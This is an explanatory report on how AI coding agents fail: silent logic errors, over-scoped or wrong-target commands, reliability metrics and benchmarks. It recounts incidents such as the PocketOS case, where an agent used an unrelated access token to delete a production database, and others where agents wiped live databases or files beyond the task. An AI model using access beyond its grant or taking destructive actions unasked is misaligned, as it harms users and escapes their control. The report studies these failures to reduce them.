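Incident reports show that agents make mistakes in this kind of work. Bug fixing and setup or configuration together account for over 65% of the 547 incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, including the oversized cloud database that went unnoticed for six months. In another, from September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added an Amazon storage library to a program running on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code close to its users. The library was real, but it needed a component that Workers lacked. The agent didn't check whether the library would work there, and the live system crashed.

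Such reports can't give an error rate. Measuring one would require checking both whether the tool accepts each configuration and whether the running system does what the user asked.

### Safety calculations for construction sites

In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) made both measurements for small programs that calculate whether construction work is safe. "Vibe coding" means having a model write software and using it without reading the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 150 requests in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a worker, and three other models each wrote a Python script for every request. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the 450 scripts against the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

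Of the 450 scripts, 384 ran and 66 failed to run. Of those that ran, 174 contained incorrect safety logic, a silent failure rate of 45.3% (95% confidence interval 40.3% to 50.4%). These 174 scripts were 38.7% of all scripts and 72.5% of the 240 failures of both kinds.

| Model | Scripts that ran, of 150 | Silent failures among those that ran | 95% interval | Ran with correct logic, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
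| GPT-4o mini | 142 | 56.3% | 47.8% to 64.6% | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 41.4% | 33.2% to 50.1% | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 35.3% | 26.1% to 45.4% | 66 |

GPT-4o mini's scripts ran most often and had the highest silent failure rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's had the lowest rate, but so many of them crashed that it produced barely more correct scripts than GPT-4o mini.

In one case, a foreman asked whether scaffold planks would hold two men. OSHA requires a scaffold to support at least four times the intended load. The script written to answer the question used a weight of 180 pounds per man and a plank capacity of 500 pounds. It compared 360 with 500, without applying the factor of four, and reported that the planks were safe. The planks needed a capacity of 1,440 pounds to hold both men under the rule. With a capacity of 500, they could carry only 125 pounds, less than the weight of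 one man.

A model wrote a script for a safety manager to check whether a trench needed protection against collapse. OSHA requires protection at depths of five feet or more, unless the trench is entirely in stable rock. The model made up different limits for different soils, including one that required protection in medium-strength soil only if the trench was deeper than ten feet. It then tested a trench exactly ten feet deep and reported that no protection was needed.

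The third case shows that the silent failure rate includes scripts with faulty logic even when the answer happens to be right. A worker asked whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. The script compared an assumed rail strength of 500 newtons with the weight of a 70-kilogram person, about 687 newtons, and correctly reported that the rail was too weak. But OSHA requires rails to withstand 890 newtons regardless of who leans on them, and the script would have approved the same rail for anyone weighing 50 kilograms.

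The 45.3% figure is a poor estimate for current models. The three models tested were small ones from 2024 or 2025, and they were instructed to make up realistic values for any missing information. The judge did not have the text of the regulations and had to rely on its own knowledge of them. Two software developers who graded a sample of 90 scripts largely agreed with the judge, but they were not safety specialists. The three cases are stronger evidence of how these scripts fail, because Uddin checked each against the text of the regulations.

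### Programs that stop and programs that carry on

A programming language can make some silent failures visible by checking for errors as a program runs. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 generated programs in four languages that either failed to compile (52,669) or crashed during testing (34,057). Compiling turns source code into a program the machine can run. The programs were attempts at 1,651 contest-style problems by GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and four smaller open models, and none of these seven models is close to the current frontier.

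The table gives the main types of error as a share of each language's compile or runtime errors, for the standard prompt.

| Error | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compile errors* | | | | |
| Standard library not imported | 35.5% | 56.6% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Mismatched data types | 21.9% | 20.3% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| *Runtime errors* | | | | |
| Reading or writing outside a list's bounds | 51.1% | 60.0% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
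| Number too large for its type (overflow) | 4.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 44.0% |
| Misreading the input | 1.2% | 4.3% | 25.8% | 22.2% |
| Running out of memory | 32.0% | 10.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Among the runtime errors, overflow differs most between languages. A common whole-number type can hold values only up to 2,147,483,647. If a program uses this type to multiply 70,000 by 70,000, the correct result of 4,900,000,000 is too large to fit. Java discards the part that doesn't fit and continues with 605,032,704, and C and C++ programs often do the same. By default, Rust stops with an error in debug builds, which programmers use for testing, but continues in the optimised builds that users receive.

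Nogueira and colleagues recorded 2,508 overflow errors in Rust and 427 in the other three languages combined. The models probably made many other overflow errors in those three languages that didn't stop the program. The researchers couldn't count these because they excluded programs that ran and gave wrong output.

The usual input functions in C and C++ skip blank lines and spaces, so a program that expects a different layout may read the wrong value and continue. Java and Rust programs more often stop in that case.

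Showing a model the error message from a crash can make the error harder to notice, because the model may produce a program that runs but gives wrong output. The models had up to two more attempts after a failure. Across eight types of runtime error, the new program passed all its tests in only 3.6% to 9.9% of cases, and ran but gave wrong output in 20.1% to 33.9%. For every type, wrong output was at least 2.5 times as likely as a fix. The tests detected the wrong output, but a user without tests would have seen only that the program no longer crashed.

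### Conventions, boundaries and filters

Many of these failures come from a small detail that has several valid values. The Jin and Zhu audit contains clear examples, all written by people. One reference query is meant to search for weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf, but the database takes longitude first, so the query searches north-western Ukraine instead. Both locations are valid, so the database can't detect the mistake. The newtons and pounds in the guardrail rule carry the same risk, because a program that stores only the number 890 can't detect that someone entered pounds.

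Boundaries are another frequent source of error. Four Spider 2.0-Snow reference queries select data up to an end date but convert that date to midnight at its start, which leaves out almost all of the last day. The trench script applied a rule only at "more than ten feet", although the rule starts at five. Such an error affects only cases near the boundary, so a test with typical values may miss it.

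A missing filter can be harder to spot because nothing in the query looks wrong. In BIRD's database of Californian schools, one column separates schools from school districts. Five reference queries about schools did not filter on this column, probably because the database's documentation labelled it "unuseful". A model that followed the documentation would make the same mistake.

A query can return the wrong result because of a column's data type. A Formula 1 database stores lap times as text, which sorts character by character, so a lap of 11:00.365 comes before one of 2:05.000. A query for the slowest lap can therefore return the wrong driver. No lap in the original data exposed the error, so Jin and Zhu had to add an eleven-minute lap to reveal it. They changed the data for this reason in six of their 100 examples.

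Differences between versions and environments cause similar errors. The storage library that crashed on Cloudflare Workers was a reasonable choice for an ordinary server, and some of the shell commands in QuoteBench worked on macOS but not on Linux.

### Which errors have nearly disappeared

Newer models rarely make some of the simplest mistakes. In the C++ programs that Nogueira and colleagues studied, gpt-oss-120b left out a standard library import once, while GPT-4.1-mini did so 198 times and Gemini 2.0 Flash 532 times. Errors fell less when avoiding them required following the program's logic. In Java, gpt-oss-120b wrote code that went outside a list's bounds 55 times, compared with 136 for GPT-4.1-mini.

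Simple queries on small databases are also close to solved. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports finding 245 faulty reference answers in the development set of the original 2018 Spider benchmark. The paper's system answered 96.5% of the other questions correctly.

Models still have trouble working out which quantity a business question refers to. Tomitsuka and colleagues tested this with a simulated New York food delivery company whose database had 81 million orders and 235 tables. Agents had to investigate the data and then act, for instance by banning fraudulent accounts or filing a forecast. The simulator recorded what had really happened, so the scores didn't depend on reference queries written by people. In September 2026 the best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored at least 95 out of 100 on 34.8% of the 210 tasks, and nine models averaged below 35 points. The models often analysed the wrong quantity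 or pursued the wrong objective.

In one task, the agent sees data up to the end of April and has to forecast a cost for May that depends on a minimum-pay rule for couriers. An agent that repeats April's cost of $1.44 million is wrong by $1.41 million. The reference solution combines six tables to work out the rule.

Many of these tasks also require statistics or optimisation, and an agent that files nothing usually scores zero, so not all the unsolved tasks involve faulty queries or silent failures. Real company databases may be harder because they can contain outdated tables that contradict the current ones. The simulated database has none, which the consultants who reviewed it named as the biggest difference from their customers' systems.

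## Valid commands aimed at the wrong thing

Some harmful commands have correct syntax, options and logic, so a reader can't find the mistake from the command alone. They would be correct for a slightly different request, but they act on an object the user didn't mean or do more than the user wanted.

### Wrong target and over-scope

A command has the wrong target if it performs a valid operation on an object other than the intended one. A command is over-scoped if it is broader or more destructive than the task requires.

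Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) gives an example of a badly written command. A user asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders, and the script emptied a whole drive because it escaped quotation marks in a way that fails when one Windows shell calls another. An expert could have found that mistake just by reading the script, whereas finding a wrong target also requires knowing what the user meant.

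Suppose a code repository has three branches, or separate lines of work, that nobody has touched for months: `login-fix`, `search-test` and `new-billing`. The work in all three is already part of the main program. A user writes "remove the old branch" and means `login-fix`.

| Command | What happens | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `git branch -d login-fix` | Git deletes the intended branch | Success |
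| `git branch -d logn-fix` | Git finds no such branch and stops | Badly written, clean failure |
| `git branch -d search-test` | Git deletes a different old branch | Wrong target |
| `git branch -d login-fix search-test new-billing` | Git deletes all three | Over-scope, including two wrong targets |
| `git branch -D login-fix` | Git deletes the intended branch without checking for unmerged work | Over-scope |

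The first and third commands differ only in a name, and both names are real. A model can write the wrong name because it confused two names in its context, but here the request doesn't make clear which branch to delete.

The last command leaves the repository in the same state as the first, because `login-fix` has no unmerged work to lose. It is over-scope only because it turns off a check that would have mattered if the branch had unmerged work. Comparing the final states would not reveal this, so a test also has to cover the command itself.

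It can be unclear whether a command was written incorrectly or aimed at the wrong thing. The log deletion that used `+3` instead of `+30` also removed more than the task needed, but the request stated 30 days, so anyone who compared the command with the request could have seen the error.

### Measuring what agents do with unclear requests

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, introduced UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each job has 32 versions of the request, which makes 2,208 prompts. The versions vary in three ways:

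- **Clarity of intent**, in four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- **Certainty of target**, in four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that matches several objects.
- **Reach of damage**, in two levels, from a contained development system to a shared or production system where nobody can undo a mistake.

Only the wording changes. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so differences between versions should come from the request.

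The agents worked in isolated containers without anyone approving their actions. They used real tools such as Git where possible, and imitations of heavier systems such as Kubernetes. After each run, a program compared the system's state with its state before the run and checked the record of actions. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what was intended and nothing more. One action could count as both "wrong target" and "over-scope", for example if it changed somebody else's object.

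The paper gives its main result with two different denominators. Its abstract states that 55.8% to 67.8% of "runs" crossed at least one boundary, while its introduction gives the same range for "acted runs", meaning those in which the agent did something that the scoring program recognised as an action. The detailed results show that the second version is right. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, 21.4% of all runs were safe successes and 27.0% crossed a boundary. Every acted run is one or the other, so the share of acted runs is:

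27.0 / (21.4 + 27.0) = 55.8%

As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

| Model and harness | Safe success, all runs | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, acted runs | Asked a question, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
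| Codex-5.1-mini, OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4, OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs, so it both completed the most tasks safely and did the most damage. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first.

### Ambiguity makes agents guess, and danger barely slows them

The next table shows how often each agent acted as each variable went from clearest to least clear, or, for reach, from low to high.

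| Model and harness | Intent: clear → vague | Target: named → vague | Reach: contained → shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 60.3% → 42.3% | 65.3% → 36.4% | 50.0% → 46.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 58.0% → 41.3% | 63.7% → 38.6% | 49.3% → 46.1% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, Codex | 61.9% → 35.9% | 51.7% → 43.7% | 47.4% → 48.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, OpenCode | 62.8% → 44.6% | 64.7% → 51.7% | 60.0% → 55.0% |
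| DeepSeek-v4, OpenCode | 87.0% → 81.5% | 82.9% → 81.3% | 83.1% → 83.0% |

Vague requests made most of the agents more hesitant, but even the most cautious one acted on over a third of the requests with the vaguest targets. Those actions were usually wrong. The following figures combine all five configurations, with more weight on DeepSeek-v4, and cover only the runs in which an agent acted.

| Change in the request | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
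|---|---|---|---|
| Target: named → vague | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent: clear → vague | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Reach: contained → shared | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Ji and colleagues found in the logs that agents given a vague target picked a plausible object from their surroundings and acted on it without confirming the choice. An agent can often recover from vague wording about the action if only one object fits, but if several fit, acting on one won't reveal which one the user meant.

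An agent picking at random among three candidates would be right a third of the time, well above 8.6%. Either there were often more than three candidates or the agents often acted on several at once. The high rate of over-scope suggests that they acted on several at least sometimes.

The reach of the damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted or how well they did. Explicit refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. This test is weaker than the other two because reach had only two levels and only the wording changed between them. An agent that inspected the system would have seen the same thing in both cases. Still, most human operators would slow down on learning that a command was for a production system.

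The over-scope rate also depended on what the agent had to change. In seven of the nine kinds of system, the safe action changes one self-contained object, such as an issue or a build folder, and 14.4% to 37.6% of runs were over-scope. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. In these systems one setting often affects many things, so an agent that edits a shared rule to silence one alert can silence others too.

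These percentages don't measure the error rate in everyday work. Most of the prompts are deliberately vague, and a real operator would often know from earlier conversations which branch was "the old one". The scoring accepts only one correct action per job, so it may mark a defensible alternative as wrong. All three models are well behind the best current ones.

### When an agent should ask

Asking costs the user some time, and guessing risks acting on the wrong object. Let q be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, C the cost of acting on the wrong object, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is cheaper on average when:

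(1 − q) × C > c

If an agent has to choose among three equally likely branches, its probability of guessing right, q, is 1/3. If restoring a branch takes 30 minutes and answering a question takes one minute, guessing loses 20 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the agent is 95% sure and a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, guessing loses half a minute on average, so it should go ahead. If it is just as sure but a mistake would mean spending 100 hours rebuilding a production database, guessing loses five hours on average, so it should ask.

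Whether an agent asks should therefore depend on both the ambiguity and the potential damage. In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but potential damage had little effect. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 42.0% of runs when the damage would be contained and 47.1% when it wouldn't. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which branch the user means, whereas a warning about production gives it nothing specific to ask. Very vague intent had a similar effect. The share of runs in which Haiku asked peaked at 63.1% at the third level of vagueness and fell to 49.6% at the fourth.

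The harness also affects how often a model asks the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex makes asking an explicit option, and they recommend harnesses that have a tool for it.

Their results give only weak support for that recommendation. Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in the Codex harness than in OpenCode, but it crossed a boundary about as often (32.6% of all runs versus 32.2%) and had fewer safe successes (15.5% versus 25.3%). The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and harmless plans more often than wrong actions. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking. The benchmark ended each run when the model asked a question, so it couldn't measure whether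 an answer would have led to the right action.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes a data loss on April 24, 2026. Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging (test) environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

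The agent found an access token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent used it to send Railway an instruction containing `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`. This deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

The command was valid and did what its name implies. It exceeded the task's scope because fixing a credential did not require deleting anything, and it had the wrong target because the agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A person reading the command would have had trouble spotting the second error because the volume's identifier doesn't show which environment it belongs to.

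Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's account differs on what was lost. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the volume's backups had disappeared with it and Railway couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company also keeps off-site backups, the deletion only made backups look unavailable, and PocketOS got all its data back. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, also reports a recovery, two days later. The accounts are compatible if Crane wrote before the recovery, so the deletion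 probably disrupted PocketOS without permanently destroying its data.

They disagree more directly about the token. Crane says all of Railway's tokens had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

### A production database treated as disposable, July 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about a personal website. The developer had asked Claude Opus 5 to rework the site's comparison pages, connected it to the live database, and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

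The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent passed the live database's address as `--shadow-database-url`, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from outdated instructions.

This is almost purely a wrong-target error. The command, option and address were all real, and the same line would have been harmless with a different address.

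The reset affected all 22 tables, including those holding users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old instructions didn't mention them. The agent discovered the damage on its own a few minutes later and told the developer it was at fault. Backups and other copies supplied much of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

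Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports another case involving the same model, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

### 48,000 deleted files, September 2026

The largest of these losses happened on a Windows computer. A developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer asked it to change only copies of the files. The first ten repair tasks went well, and the eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

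*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detail about what the agent ran. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

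The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The developer believes the other 48,218 were live files. The deletion took 103 seconds and also damaged the local Git history. The developer had no current copy on another machine. The agent wrote "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something" when the script had finished.

This case is harder to classify. The agent deleted the mirror as intended, but the deletion also went beyond it. The script was also badly written, because a careful programmer would have made it check for junctions. It would have worked on a mirror without them.

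All the news reports go back to one Reddit post, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss.

### Errors that cause no outage

People noticed all three losses within minutes or hours. A deleted database stops the service that depends on it, and in the July and September cases the agent also reported the damage. These cases, like the user reports that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, can't show how often such losses go unnoticed.

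Errors in several UnderSpecBench jobs would be harder to notice. If an agent silences the wrong alert, the mistake has no effect until the fault that the alert was meant to catch occurs. If it shortens the retention period on the wrong set of logs, the loss can go unnoticed for as long as the one from the `+3` deletion.

In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied what they call harmful success, where an agent completes the task but also causes damage that nobody asked for. Users are especially likely to miss this kind of error. In one example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of `file2.txt` to `file1.txt` without adding them twice if it runs again. The agent's script adds the text and then empties `file2.txt`. Running it again adds nothing, and `file1.txt` is correct, but the user has lost the original `file2.txt`.

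Each of the 150 tasks has one test for the requested result and another for a particular kind of harm. Four models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but in 58.2% of all tasks they did what was asked and also caused the harm. About 61% of the completed tasks therefore involved harm that a test of the requested result alone would have missed.

That rate comes from tasks designed to elicit harm. Chen and colleagues had a model reword ordinary tasks until a weaker agent both completed them and did harm, then kept the best examples. Many of these tasks also led stronger models to do harm, but ordinary tasks do so far less often.

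*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on more routine requests, running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Coder-30B in the harnesses smolagents and OpenHands. In 8.0% to 24.0% of cases where the agents had to delete, add or move code in a repository's files, they deleted at least one file that nobody had asked them to delete. When the same agents only had to write a function, the rate was at most 0.5%. Some of the deletions may have been wrong guesses, because one of the file tasks required the agent to find and remove a file that didn't belong.

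### Permissions, instructions and the model

After each of these incidents, many commenters blamed the user. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, describes this reaction to Crane's post. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports criticism of the developer for not keeping remote backups. In an article on the July case, Antipov puts part of the blame on giving an agent unrestricted access to a live database.

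The argument for limiting permissions is strong. If the PocketOS agent's token had only been able to manage web addresses, the agent could have made the same decision and received an error. Railway responded by changing its system so that every deletion made through this route can be undone for 48 hours. But users can't always limit an agent easily. Crane did not know what the token could do, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which restricts the files a command can reach, doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer.

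Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation. Ji and colleagues present PocketOS as a case of an unclear request, but by Crane's account nobody had asked for a deletion. In September, the developer had reportedly told the agent to leave the originals alone. Clearer requests do help. In UnderSpecBench, naming the target cut wrong-target errors from 75.1% to 9.6% of runs in which the agent acted, but 31.4% of those runs still went beyond the requested scope.

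Rules written in advance can also fail to cover a destructive command. The PocketOS agent cited a rule against destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, but anyone who understood the rule's purpose would have applied it to the deletion too.

Competent operators sometimes act on the wrong system too, which is one reason companies restrict permissions. Ji and colleagues based one of their jobs on the deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017, long before anyone used coding agents. The usual reply that a competent operator would have asked first therefore overstates how careful people are. Abdelwahab makes a similar argument, that a person running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift.

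Permissions mostly determine how much damage a wrong command can do, while the model determines how often it writes one. UnderSpecBench keeps the agents' access fixed, so it measures the effect of the model and harness together. All five configurations guessed in cases where the request gave them good reason to ask.

A confirmation request might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, though. The agent treated the deletion as affecting only staging, so its request might have described the volume as a staging volume, and Crane might reasonably have approved it. A careful operator would first have used a read-only command to check which environment the volume belonged to.

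## From accuracy on one command to reliability over thousands

Even a model that rarely misquotes a string or picks the wrong target will eventually do both if it writes enough commands. Most published error rates come from separate attempts at separate tasks, whereas an agent may run thousands of commands a month. Its user needs to know how often something will go wrong over all of them, which an average success rate doesn't measure.

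### Accuracy, consistency and reliability

Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. Consistency is how often repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome, whether success or failure. Reliability is a harder standard to meet. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it as reproducible success across repeated runs.

Suppose two agents each score 90% on the same 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 90 and fails the other ten, while the second has a 90% chance of success on every task. A user can find the first agent's ten failures by testing and do those tasks by hand, but this won't work with the second agent, because it may fail a task it has solved before.

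Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with an outcome consistency score, the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0. The second scores 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.

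Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models handled tool errors well, but many were sensitive to changes in wording, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". A combined score for consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the models' stated confidence rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on the assistant tasks. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are behind the current best.

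### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures of repeated attempts have similar names and very different meanings. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@8 is almost exactly 100% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@8 suits work where a program can test every attempt and discard the failures. It is a poor guide for commands that delete files or send payments, because a failed attempt has already done damage.

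Estimates of pass^k from a few runs are very noisy. If c of n runs succeed, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with seven it would have been zero. The estimate is right on average over many tasks, but it is unreliable for a single task.

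*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that the formula p^k also fails when attempts are not independent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. It tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with 20 attempts per model at each task. A program inspected the final records and rejected wrong, missing or extra changes. The last column below applies the formula to each model's average success rate.

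| Model | Average success | All 20 attempts succeeded | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.0015% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.0002% |

Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half the tasks every time and had a success rate of about 36% on the rest. Kimi-K3's average success rate was 9 points lower, but the share of tasks it always got right was 30 points lower, so a company comparing only their averages would miss most of the difference in reliability.

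Some failures are repeatable. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 (the share of tasks solved in all three attempts) and pass@3 (the share solved in at least one) on one group of tasks. It therefore solved each of those tasks in all three attempts or in none, so retrying never helped.

### How errors accumulate over a session

If each command an agent writes has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that 100 commands are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If 30% of errors are silent, each command has a 0.3% chance of failing silently, and the chance of at least one silent failure in 100 commands is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26%. The next table shows the same calculation for other accuracies and numbers of commands.

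| Accuracy per command | 100 commands | 1,000 commands | 10,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors can run about ten times as many commands with the same risk of an error. In QuoteBench, a shell test with deliberate traps, about 1% of commands failed silently. At that rate, an agent would have a 50% chance of at least one silent failure in 69 commands, though routine work is probably easier.

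These figures change a great deal when errors share a cause. Suppose the agent starts in the wrong directory in 1% of sessions, which makes all 100 of its commands wrong, and otherwise makes no errors. Accuracy per command is still 99%, but the chance of a perfect session is 99%, instead of the 37% it would be if errors were independent. The expected number of wrong commands is the same, but they all fall in about one session in 100. That session may do much more damage than one wrong command in each of 100 sessions, but it is also more likely to be noticed.

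Self-correction helps mainly with visible errors. Agents in an experiment described earlier recovered correctly from 19% to 68% of tool faults. If they recovered from clean failures at the same rates, the chance of ending a 100-command session with no uncorrected error would rise from 37% to between 42% and 59%. The chance of a silent failure would stay at 26%, because no error message would prompt the agent to try again. At the 68% recovery rate, silent failures would make up 57% of the remaining errors, compared with 30% of errors before correction. These figures are too pessimistic for agents that check their results, for instance by listing a directory after a deletion, because such agents can catch some silent failures.

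People also correct some errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate partly reflects the researchers' help.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relates success to the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a human expert. Each agent attempts over a hundred software tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it predicts 80%.

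The required success rate makes a large difference. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. The slope is invented, but the curve has the same general form as METR's.

| Required success rate | Odds of success | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 hour |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 2.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 14 seconds |

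METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, though they would still be much shorter.

The curve may also make short tasks look safer than they are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly changed with length. Splitting a 30-minute job into three-minute pieces may therefore leave each piece almost as likely to fail as the whole job, while giving the agent ten chances to fail.

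A model can consistently succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Measurements of recent models are very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too easy for the strongest models. METR (2026) also estimated that correcting errors in the human times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%,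 but would generally raise the 80% horizons.

Horizons in real work seem to be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizon was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the strongest models as of September 1, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the implied horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 177 times the implied horizon of about 9 minutes at Google.

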